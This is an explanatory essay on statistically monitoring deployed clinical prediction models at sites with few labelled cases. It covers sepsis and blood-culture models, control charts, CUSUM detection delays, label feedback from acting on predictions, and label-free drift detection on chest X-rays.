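# Monitoring a deployed AI model when a site has too little data to validate it

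## Why a small site cannot easily check a model

Monitoring a deployed machine-learning model means collecting data from it while it is in use and checking whether it still works as well as it should. As with other software, engineers watch for crashes, slow responses and error messages, but a model can get worse without producing any of these. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes such silent failures, in which the system stays available and returns valid-looking answers while the quality of its predictions falls. The review also suggests that the evidence for existing remedies is limited, since only nine of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool evaluate it in live production.

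Finding a silent failure requires comparing the model's predictions with the true answers, called labels. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a score, and staff get an alert when the score is above a threshold the hospital has picked. The label arrives later, once the medical record shows whether the patient developed sepsis. A loss function turns each pair of prediction and label into a number, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The model's risk is its average loss over the cases it now receives. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write this as $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, where $f$ is the model, $X$ the input, $Y$ the label and $\ell$ the loss. Most patients do not have sepsis, so a model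 that never raised an alert would have a low error rate. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, is therefore often more informative.

Developers measure a model's performance before launch, but the result may not hold for other patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, at four large US health systems that had each fine-tuned it on their own historical patients. Its AUROC (the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without) still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could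 catch a very different share of cases.

A hospital cannot infer a model's AUROC on its own patients from figures reported elsewhere, because the model may do better or worse at a new site. Two of the four systems exceeded the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its internal validation. Epic's tools more often seem to do worse at new sites, though. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that AUROC in real-world studies was highly variable and lower than the company's own figures.

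Performance also changes at a single site over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive-care admissions from 2008–2010 on admissions from 2017–2019. Among 100 consecutive patients, of whom about 11 would have sepsis, the model would miss one more true case than in its original period and raise seven more false alerts. Staff might notice the extra false alerts and complain, but one more missed case in 11 would not prompt such complaints. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources, according to the same study, so the nurses' complaints alone do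 not prove that the model had got worse.

### How the data can change

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give a medical example of each of the standard types of shift.

- Input shift, or covariate shift, is a change in the cases a model receives, $P(X)$, while the link from case to outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Developers build a model on elderly patients, and a clinic then uses it on younger ones to whom the same diagnostic logic applies.
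- Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, $P(Y)$, while patients with a given outcome look the same as before. An outbreak makes a once-rare disease common.
- Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ itself. New clinical guidelines assign a different diagnosis to a patient with the same features.

The distinction matters for monitoring because a site can detect a change in the inputs without labels, but it cannot detect pure concept shift that way. Pure concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so collecting more unlabelled cases does not help.

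Label shift can harm a model's predictions in ways that some performance measures miss. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and moved to one where 20% do. It may still rank patients correctly while understating everyone's risk. The model is then no longer calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities do not match how often the outcome occurs. Guan and colleagues also cite a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury, in which ranking held steady while calibration worsened.

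Real changes are rarely just input shift or just label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that a flu season or epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. They think alarms should be based on whether a shift is harmful or benign, rather than on its type, because harm is what matters to a user. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk beyond a stated tolerance.

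### Whether the data changed, and whether the model got worse

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, turn these two questions into two hypothesis tests. (They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a surveillance plan for the period after deployment.) Each test sets a null hypothesis $H_0$, which stands until the data speak strongly enough against it, beside an alternative $H_1$. The test for a change in the data is

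$$H_0: p_{t_0} = p_{t_1} \qquad H_1: p_{t_0} \neq p_{t_1}$$

where $p_{t_0}$ is the distribution of the data before deployment and $p_{t_1}$ the distribution afterwards. The test for a fall in performance is

$$H_0: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \leq \tau \qquad H_1: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} > \tau$$

where $M$ is a performance score such as accuracy and $\tau$ is the largest drop that the users will accept. If $M$ is accuracy and the loss counts errors, a drop in $M$ is simply a rise in risk. In both tests the analyst computes a statistic from the two samples and rejects $H_0$ if it exceeds a critical value. Dolin and colleagues also give a version that leaves the launch performance out and compares the current score with a fixed floor, $H_0: M_{t_1} \geq \tau_{\text{spec}}$.

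The two tests can easily disagree. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulated examples, the share of cases in one class falls from 70% to 30%. The data have changed, but a model that separates the two classes well continues to do so. An alarm here would cause needless expense and delay. Concept shift can produce the opposite disagreement, in which the inputs stay the same but the model fails.

A hospital mostly cares about a model's performance, but testing performance directly requires labels, which Dolin and colleagues describe as often delayed, costly or unavailable. Their scheme tests the data first and tests performance only if it finds a significant change in the data. This saves labels but seems risky at a low-volume site, because a data test on few cases will often miss a real change, and then nobody tests performance.

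### What twenty cases can show

Suppose a hospital has collected 20 patients who had sepsis, and the model flagged 18 of them. The observed sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true sensitivity were at the lower end, the model would flag 18 or more of the 20 only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 18 or fewer would be equally rare. So the hospital cannot tell whether the model is excellent or misses nearly a third of cases.

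More data narrows the interval slowly, because halving its width takes roughly four times as many cases. With 180 of 200 cases caught, the interval is still about 85% to 94%.

A site needs true cases to check a model, and these are much scarcer than patients. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 3.3% of 227,091 hospital encounters met the criteria for sepsis. At that rate, 20 true cases take about 600 encounters, and 200 take about 6,000. The rate varied from 1.8% to 6.4% among the four systems (after the exclusion of some very early cases), so 20 cases could take anywhere from about 300 to 1,100 encounters.

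A record with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported zero complications of the rule of three. If an event has not happened in $n$ cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about $3/n$, for $n$ above 30. If each case fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$, so $p \approx 3/n$ when $p$ is small. No failures in 50 cases is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 cases without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

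Both calculations assume that the cases are independent and that the true rate stays fixed while the site collects them. If a site needs two years to collect its cases, the true rate may drift during that time, and the site's estimate will be an average over the whole period.

### False alarms, power and delay

A monitor uses this uncertain evidence to decide whether to raise an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when the risk is still acceptable, and its power is the probability that it raises one when the harm is real. With the number of cases fixed, moving the threshold to lower the false-alarm rate also lowers the power.

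Take the 20 true cases again, and suppose the hospital will accept any sensitivity of 90% or more. It could sound the alarm at four missed cases, or hold out for five or six. Binomial arithmetic gives the consequences:

| Alarm when the model misses at least | False-alarm rate (true sensitivity 90%) | Power if sensitivity is 80% | Power if sensitivity is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 13% | 59% | 89% |
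| 5 of 20 | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 6 of 20 | 1% | 20% | 58% |

A hospital that keeps its false-alarm rate below 5% will miss a doubling of the model's failure rate, from 10% to 20%, nearly two-thirds of the time. To catch that doubling 80% of the time at the same false-alarm rate, it would need between 70 and 80 true cases. At a sepsis rate of 3.3%, collecting that many cases would take well over 2,000 encounters.

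The hospital also cannot solve this by running the same test more often. If it applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to each month's new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%, even if nothing has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a naive correction for repeated testing makes the test too conservative.

Detection delay is the number of cases between a harmful change and the alarm, so a site with few cases waits longer for the alarm. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate the trade-off between delay and false alarms with a simulated stream of numbers whose average rises slightly after the 500th. They monitor the stream with a CUSUM, a control chart that adds up evidence of a change as it arrives. With the alarm threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A threshold of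 1 would detect the change sooner, but it also gives a false alarm at observation 112. They note that 60 observations take one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second and two months for daily data. A hospital with one sepsis case a fortnight would need more than two years.

Better methods can shorten the delay in detecting a change only so far. When false alarms are rare, the average delay (on a worst-case definition) cannot fall much below $|\log \alpha| / D$. Here $\alpha$ is one divided by the average number of cases until a false alarm, which is how Xie and colleagues define the false-alarm rate. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence of the change an average case carries. Smaller deteriorations have a smaller $D$, so they take longer to detect. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%, $D$ is about 0.15 per true case, and making false alarms ten times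 rarer adds about 15 true cases to the delay. If sensitivity drops only to 80%, $D$ is about 0.044, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 52.

### Validating at every site, repeatedly

The usual safeguard before a medical model is widely adopted is external validation, a test on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) that this is the wrong standard. Good results on one or a few outside datasets, often chosen because they were available, tell a particular hospital little about how the model will perform on its own patients. Many models also use operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care. The researchers write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining.

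One proposal is recurring local validation, in which each site tests the model on its own data before deployment and repeats the test over time. The site would first test the model on historical records. It would then run the model in silent mode, record the outputs, compare them with what happened to the patients, and use the data from that phase to fine-tune the model. A site without historical records could begin with silent mode.

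Not everyone would drop external validation. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls it essential for any tool used beyond its original setting, but also holds that no tool is ever fully validated and that validation must be repeated as populations and care change. Van Calster and co-authors (2023) likewise reject the label "externally valid", in part because patient populations differ between centres. The disagreement is narrower than the title of the 2023 proposal suggests, and both sides see a strong case for local testing.

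Local validation requires local data. Youssef and colleagues say that even small amounts collected over a short time can help to localize a model, which is plausible. But adjusting a model takes less evidence than verifying it, and a site that fine-tunes on its 20 true cases cannot then use them for an unbiased test. A hospital with 1,000 relevant encounters a year and a sepsis rate of 3.3% would need to run the model in silent mode for more than two years to detect the doubling of failures described above.

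Brown and Davis (2025) argue in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* that rural hospitals may be unable to adapt or maintain a model because each site has so few patients and often no analysts. They found only 26 studies of AI in rural US care since 2010, and half of those named the lack of data and analytic resources as a limitation. Of the 14 that dealt with predictive models, one reported validating its model on data from a different place. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) also lists patient volume among the things many rural facilities lack. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of software that detects lung nodules, reports that community hospitals still largely lack practical tools for validation after deployment.

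A small site can get more from its limited data in several ways. It can do without labels and infer problems from the inputs or the model's outputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) attempts this for rising error, but any such method depends on some assumption about how those signals relate to the model's mistakes. A site can also choose which cases to label, or combine a few true labels with many machine-made ones, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does.

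A site can also test sequentially. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, the site updates a lower confidence bound on the current risk as labels arrive, and raises an alarm once it exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus the tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds however often the site checks, so it need not fix a sample size in advance. The site can also use evidence from other sites that use the same model. How much that helps depends on how similar the sites are, which is hard to establish with 20 true cases.

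## A blood-culture model in Amsterdam: outcomes and control charts

For some hospital models, routine care produces the labels quickly. One example is a model that predicts the result of a blood culture, a test in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from a patient's blood. Emergency physicians order the test often, for fear of missing a bloodstream infection, and most results are negative. Many of the positive results come from contaminated samples, and these false positives are associated with unnecessary antibiotics and longer hospital stays. *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2022) presents the model, which is meant to identify patients who could safely go without the test. It estimates the probability that a culture will grow a real pathogen from the patient's age, sex, six vital signs and 18 laboratory tests.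 The researchers trained it on 6,421 emergency visits to VU Medical Center in Amsterdam. Its AUROC was 0.81 on other patients from the same hospital and between 0.75 and 0.80 at three other hospitals, one of them in Boston.

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this performance lasted. The researchers ran the model in the background of the records system at Amsterdam UMC, which includes VU Medical Center, from October 2021 to September 2022. Once a patient's record held at least a fifth of the vital signs and a fifth of the laboratory results, the software produced a prediction and updated it every 20 minutes. Physicians could not see the predictions, so the model did not influence whom they tested or treated. The researchers then compared the last prediction of each visit with the culture result.

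Over the year, 3,035 visits included a culture. About 407 (13.4%) were positive, with contaminated samples counted as negative. That is about 34 true cases a month, about as many as a hospital with 1,000 encounters a year and a sepsis rate of 3.3% has in a whole year. This is therefore close to a best case for monitoring with labels.

### What the charts flagged

The researchers used control charts, which come from industrial manufacturing. A control chart plots a statistic over time between two limits, set so that ordinary variation rarely crosses them. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) distinguish unavoidable variation in a medical model's performance ("common-cause") from variation that reflects an unexpected change in the system ("special-cause"). The chart should raise an alarm only for special-cause variation, and the hospital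 then looks for the reason.

Schinkel and colleagues scored the model once a month and drew two charts for each score. An individuals chart plots the monthly values, and a moving-range chart plots the difference between each month and the one before. The usual limits on an individuals chart lie 2.66 average moving ranges above and below the mean, which is about three standard deviations. The scores included the AUC (another name for the AUROC), the AUPRC and the Brier score. The AUPRC puts more weight than the AUC on how many of the patients with high predicted probabilities are truly positive. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The researchers also charted outcome rates and some patient characteristics.

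| Monthly measure | Average | Lowest and highest month | Outside the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.68–0.86 | No |
| AUPRC | 0.41 | 0.26–0.50 | No |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.076–0.114 | No |
| Positive cultures | 13.4% | 9.2–15.6% | No |
| Contaminated cultures | 10.3% | 7.4–14.6% | No |
| Hospital admissions | 63.4% | fell over the year | Yes |

Only the admission rate went out of control. The researchers attributed much of its fall to changing COVID-19 rules and treatment (328 of the visits involved COVID-19). Because the performance charts stayed in control, they concluded that the model was robust to changing conditions and needed no recalibration. An update to February 2023 gave the same result.

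The model may well have been stable, but the charts are weak evidence for it. With about 34 positive and 220 negative cultures a month, the monthly AUC of a model whose true AUC never moves from 0.78 would still have a standard error of about 0.05. Chance alone could therefore produce the observed range of 0.68 to 0.86. It would also put the lower control limit at about 0.63. Suppose the true AUC had dropped to 0.70, which is worse than the model did at any of the validation hospitals. Each month would then have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of falling below the limit, and the alarm would have taken nine or ten months on average. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.02 for the AUC, but twelve monthly values that span 0.18 must have one of nearly 0.04 or more.)

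The limits also came from the same year's data, so the charts test whether the months resemble each other, not whether the model meets a standard. Contamination averaged 10.3% that year, compared with 6.3% in the training data, and positive cultures averaged 13.4%, compared with 11.5%. Neither chart raised an alarm, because both rates were already high when the charts began. Part of the rise in contamination may reflect the hospital's second location, where the rate had been 10.6% in the earlier validation.

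The stable Brier score of 0.10 is also weaker evidence of good calibration than Schinkel and colleagues take it to be. Giving every patient the same 13.4% risk would score 0.116, and that benchmark changes with the share of positive cultures. In a month with few infections, the Brier score will be good almost regardless of the model.

### Adding up the evidence case by case

On an individuals chart, each month is checked against the limits separately, so a run of mediocre months raises no alarm unless one of them crosses a limit. Some versions add rules for such runs. Feng and colleagues recommend charts of this type for detecting isolated errors. For lasting deterioration, they point to methods that use the whole stream of observations, the best known of which is the CUSUM.

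The CUSUM builds on a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. The user first picks two error rates, a tolerated rate $p_0$ and an unacceptable rate $p_1$. For each labelled case, one asks how much more probable the observed result is under $p_1$ than under $p_0$, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and adds it to a running total:

$$\lambda_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} W_t, \qquad W_t = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if the model was wrong} \\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if it was right} \end{cases}$$

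With a tolerated error rate of 10% and an unacceptable rate of 30%, each error adds 1.10 to the running total and each correct prediction subtracts 0.25. The test ends when the total rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. The user concludes that the error rate is unacceptable in the first case and tolerable in the second.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) call the optimality of this test extraordinary in *Beyond boundaries*, their review of the field. No other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer cases on average, whichever of the two rates is true. The proof assumes that the cases are independent and all come from one distribution. The upper threshold is easy to choose. If it is set at $\log A$ and the true rate is $p_0$, the chance that the total ever reaches it is at most $1/A$, because the likelihood ratio then behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair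 game, which rarely grows a thousandfold. Anytime-valid tests use the same fact.

A drawback of Wald's test for monitoring is that it compares two error rates that each hold from the first case on, whereas a deployed model may work well for years and then get worse. With a tolerated rate of 10% and an unacceptable rate of 15%, each case lowers the test's running total by 0.011 on average while the model's error rate is 10%. After 500 cases the total is about −5.4, if the test has not already stopped at its lower threshold. If the error rate then rises to 15%, the total climbs by only 0.012 a case on average, so it takes about 445 cases to return to zero.

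In 1954 E. S. Page removed this handicap by never letting the total fall below zero. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the update rule as

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t)$$

where $C_0 = 0$ and the weights $W_t$ are the ones above. With the weights for 10% and 30%, suppose the model is right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong again. The score goes 0, 1.10, 0.85, 1.95, 3.04. The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $b$. At $b = \log 1000 \approx 6.91$, seven errors in a row would be enough, and so would a longer stretch in which errors are merely too frequent. While the model is fine the score keeps sinking back to zero, and after a deterioration it tends to climb.

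According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), Page's rule has the shortest worst-case delay of any method that keeps false alarms equally rare. This assumes that the user has specified both distributions correctly, but nobody knows in advance how bad a failing model will be. A chart tuned to detect a rise to 30% will be slow to detect a rise to 15%.

A CUSUM of this kind also needs a result for each case, and an AUC can only be calculated for a batch. Amsterdam could have tracked missed infections instead. The researchers proposed skipping the culture if the predicted risk was below 5%. Each patient with a proven infection would be one labelled case, and the model would be wrong if it gave that patient a risk below 5%. In a first test on 590 patients, Schinkel and colleagues found that this rule would have missed 5 of 76 pathogens, a miss rate of 6.6%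 (95% confidence interval about 2% to 15%).

### Average run length

The standard measure of a chart's behaviour is its average run length, the mean number of cases until an alarm. The run length while the process is in control measures how rare false alarms are, and the run length after a deterioration is the detection delay. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains that charts monitoring surgeons' results use the same two measures. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the in-control run length grows like $e^b$ as the threshold $b$ rises, while the detection delay grows only like $b$. Raising the threshold therefore makes false alarms far rarer but only modestly increases the delay.

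The average run length can mislead a small site, though. Run lengths have a long right tail, so a chart with an in-control average of 1,000 cases has close to a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 cases and a 50% chance of one within about 700. Hubig and colleagues think this makes the average hard for clinicians to use, so they instead fix the probability of a false alarm within a year. Their software simulates 100,000 years of acceptable results at a hospital's actual volume and records the highest score in each year. If the hospital wants a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score that 5% of the simulated years exceed.

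They then tested such charts on simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 cases a year. These sizes came from quality data in Bavaria, where regulators compare annual averages and up to a year and a half can pass between an event and any intervention. In the best result, for an indicator with a normal failure rate of 19%, a large hospital's chart caught 99% of deteriorations within the year, but only with the loosest false-alarm rate (5%) and a tripling of the odds of failure. Most of the charts had low power, and at the smallest hospitals most deteriorations set off no alarm within the year. For a rare complication with a normal rate of 1.25%, a single event at a small hospital was enough to set off the alarm, which pushed the false-alarm rate above its target.

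### What the evidence costs

To first order, a CUSUM's expected delay has the same form as the lower limit on delay given earlier. The score must climb from zero to $\log A$, and after the deterioration it climbs by an average of $D$ per case, so

$$\text{cases needed} \approx \frac{\log A}{D}, \qquad D = p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the new and the tolerated error rate, and $A$ sets how rare false alarms are. Take a tolerance of 10% and $A = 1{,}000$, so that $\log A = 6.91$. If the error rate rises to 15%, then

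$$D = 0.15 \times \log 1.5 + 0.85 \times \log\frac{0.85}{0.90} = 0.0608 - 0.0486 = 0.0122$$

and the alarm takes about 565 labelled cases. For a rise to 30%, $D$ is 0.154 and the alarm takes about 45.

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Evidence per case ($D$) | Labelled cases needed | Time at 100 labelled cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0122 | 565 | 5.6 years |
| 20% | 0.0444 | 156 | 1.6 years |
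| 30% | 0.154 | 45 | 5 months |

A site with 100 labelled cases a year would therefore detect a collapse in the model's performance within months, but it would probably replace the model before detecting a rise in missed infections from 10% to 15%. Amsterdam, with about 407 proven infections a year, would need about 17 months to detect that rise and six weeks to detect a rise to 30%.

These figures are averages, and they assume that every label arrives at once and that the chart's $p_1$ matches the real new rate. They are also somewhat pessimistic for a site that can accept more false alarms. Setting $A$ to 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 cases between false alarms, but the actual average is much higher when the two error rates are close. For 10% against 15%, the standard CUSUM approximations give about 100,000 cases, or a thousand years at the small site. If the site would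 accept one false alarm per 1,000 cases, it could lower $A$ to about 13 and detect the rise to 15% after roughly 140 cases. That would still take 17 months, during which the model would make 50% more errors than the site had agreed to tolerate.

A site could also choose a more informative label. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a CUSUM raised its alarm five patients after a change in how blood pressure depended on the model's inputs. The simulated change was large, but using a pressure reading as the outcome probably also helped, because it gives more information about the size of an error than a yes-or-no outcome does.

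### When using the model changes the labels

Because the Amsterdam researchers hid the predictions, each label so far has been a fair record of what would have happened without the model. Once physicians act on a model's output, the labels can mislead in two ways, even if the hospital collects all of them.

In the first, acting on the model's advice removes the label. *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* (van der Zaag, Bhagirath and colleagues, 2024) describes the randomised trial that followed the Amsterdam model's background testing. The trial began in February 2024, aims for 7,584 patients in several Dutch hospitals, and should complete its follow-up in February 2027. TrialX's copy of the registry entry, *Appropriate Use of Blood Cultures in the Emergency Department Through Machine Learning*, still listed it as recruiting in May 2026.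 In the intervention group, the study team cancels the culture if the predicted risk is below 5%. The sample is then lost, so nobody can find out later whether it would have grown a pathogen.

In the earlier test on 590 patients, the 5% rule would have cancelled 179 cultures, about 30%, and left 411. The remaining patients all have a predicted risk of 5% or more, so a count of missed infections among them would be zero however many infections the model missed. The share of positive cultures would rise from 12.9% to 17.3% (if each pathogen came from a different patient), and a chart of that share might well raise an alarm although the patients had not changed. The share could also fall if physicians used the tool on a broader group of patients, which Schinkel and colleagues expect they may be tempted to do.

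In the second, the model's advice leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Feng and colleagues give the example of a system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within the next 30 minutes. Staff respond with fluids or drugs, and the patient's pressure stays up. The warning may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked. Suppose 70 out of 100 warnings are correct and treatment prevents half of the episodes. The record will then show 35 correct warnings and 65 false ones, and a control chart would show a serious deterioration. Because better treatment makes the model look worse, Feng and colleagues expect an effective system to show an apparent decline sooner.

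Real data can be just as ambiguous. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of data, actual readmissions seemed to be falling relative to predicted ones. Care might have improved or the model's calibration might have slipped, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. Retraining the model can do lasting damage if the hospital mistakes better care for poor calibration. For example, if patients with an alarming pattern of vital signs do well because staff treat them, a retrained model may learn that the pattern is harmless.

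### Remedies and their costs

The best remedy statistically is to withhold the model's output for a random subset of patients. The model then can't influence their care, so their labels give an unbiased estimate of its performance. Feng and colleagues prefer this approach for that reason but doubt that hospitals will find it ethically acceptable, since quality-improvement work normally permits only small departures from standard care.

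How serious this objection is depends on what the model does. Withholding a low-blood-pressure warning may harm a patient, whereas withholding a blood-culture prediction means the patient gets the culture that physicians would have ordered anyway, with some extra contaminated results. In the control arm of the Amsterdam trial, physicians do not see the predictions and the laboratory analyses every culture. About 1,100 of the 3,792 patients planned for that arm should have a predicted risk below 5%, and the researchers will be able to count the infections among them. They plan to check the model's performance every three months. However, the trial leaves out patients who cannot give consent, and these may include some of the sickest.

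After a trial, a hospital would probably want to withhold far fewer predictions. Suppose a site orders 100 cultures a year, the rule would cancel 30 of them, and the laboratory analyses a random tenth of those 30 anyway, which yields three labels a year. In the test on 590 patients, 5 of the 179 low-risk patients (2.8%) had a pathogen. At that rate, the site would see about one missed infection every 12 years, compared with one every 1.2 years if the laboratory analysed all 30.

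Surrogate outcomes do not require withholding anything. If a model predicts 30-day survival, Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking how well it predicts five-day survival, to detect problems earlier. They argue that such a surrogate need not meet the strict standards of drug trials, because a false alarm in monitoring is much less serious than a wrong conclusion about a drug. This seems right, but they propose surrogates as an answer to slow labels. Surrogates do not solve the second problem, because treatment can change five-day survival just as it changes 30-day survival.

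A hospital can also track an outcome that it observes whatever the model advises. The Amsterdam trial's main outcome is death within 30 days, which the researchers can record for patients with and without a culture. But most deaths have little to do with a skipped blood culture, so the comparison needs many patients. Mortality in the emergency patients who had cultures was 7.6%, and the trial has to rule out a relative increase of 25%, to 9.5%. Van der Zaag and colleagues calculated that this requires 6,066 patients for 80% power, before allowing for dropouts. A single site with 100 patients a year would need more than 60 years to enroll that many.

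The third remedy is causal adjustment, which uses existing records to estimate what would have happened without the model. One common version weights each labelled patient by one divided by the probability that such a patient gets a label. If physicians order cultures for one in five patients of a certain type, each of those cultures counts five times. The method doesn't change any patient's care, but it relies on strong assumptions, including that the records contain everything that influenced both the physician's decision and the outcome. Feng and colleagues stress that in continuous monitoring this must hold at every point in time.

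Weighting also needs every type of patient to have some chance of a label. A strict 5% rule violates this because patients below the cut-off never get a culture. There is then nobody to give extra weight to, and no statistical adjustment can supply the missing results. If the laboratory analyses a random share of the cancelled cultures, the probabilities are known by design and don't have to be estimated. Adjustment therefore needs some random withholding first in this case. Feng and colleagues conclude that there is no definitive solution yet.

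### When a detectable change does not matter

When a hospital has plenty of data, standard tests for drift can pick up changes that are statistically significant but too small to matter for patients, as Davis and colleagues point out. Users may then reasonably ask why they should pause or update a tool that still works well for them. Even a large change may not reflect a fault in the model. At Vanderbilt, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients for each one who later had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136, after the hospital started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. In the original group, it was still 22. Whether 136 is acceptable depends on the resources screening requires, which a control chart doesn't show.

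This objection is strongest against charts like the ones in Amsterdam, whose limits come from the model's own past variation. A CUSUM at least requires the user to specify a tolerated and an unacceptable rate, although someone still has to choose them well. Davis and colleagues consider how to define clinically acceptable performance an open research question. They add that drift does most harm when it affects predictions near the threshold at which physicians act. An AUC can easily miss such drift because it averages over all thresholds.

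A hospital that skips blood cultures below a predicted risk of 5% has in effect decided that one missed infection is as bad as 19 unnecessary cultures. By that standard, the rule is worth using as long as fewer than 5% of the skipped patients have an infection, and the 2.8% in the first test is below that limit. A CUSUM with 5% as the tolerated rate, 10% as the unacceptable rate and $A = 1{,}000$ would need about 334 labelled low-risk patients to detect a rise to 10%. Amsterdam sees that many in four to five months, but to label them all it would have to analyse every culture that the model was meant to avoid. The site with 100 cultures a year would have to do the same for 11 years.

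## Chest X-rays: detecting changed inputs without labels

A hospital can check, without waiting for any diagnosis, whether this month's X-rays differ from the ones it used to validate its model. If they do, the validation may no longer apply. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested how well this works on 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults. The images were taken at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, between January 2016 and December 2020, a period that includes the arrival of COVID-19.

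The model was a neural network that estimates the probability of each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, from an X-ray. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the hospital's images, then compared four ways to detect a change. One tracked the model's AUROC, which requires labels. The other three were label-free detectors that used image features, the model's outputs, or both.

### How a label-free detector works

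Each detector first describes an X-ray with a short list of numbers, since even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixel values. The image detector uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it, and keeps 512 numbers from the compressed version. The output detector uses the model's 14 probabilities. The combined detector joins the two lists.

Using the outputs is called black-box shift detection, because it needs no access to the model's inner workings. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate it with a model that flags 0.1% of patients for pneumonia in autumn and 5% in January. The model is the same, so the patients must have changed. Under label shift, patients with a given outcome look the same as before, so the model also flags them at the same rate as before. The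 share of patients with each prediction $\hat{y}$ is then

$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p(\hat{y} \mid y)\, q(y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the new frequency of each outcome and $p(\hat{y} \mid y)$ comes from old labelled data. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others. If it now flags 12.5% of all patients, 10% of them must have pneumonia. The calculation fails if the assumption does, for example if a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy.

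The second step is a two-sample test, which measures how far the new cases differ from the old ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is run on one output at a time. For every possible value, it compares the share of old cases below that value with the share of new cases below it, and takes the largest gap. The 14 outputs require 14 tests, so a Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by 14.

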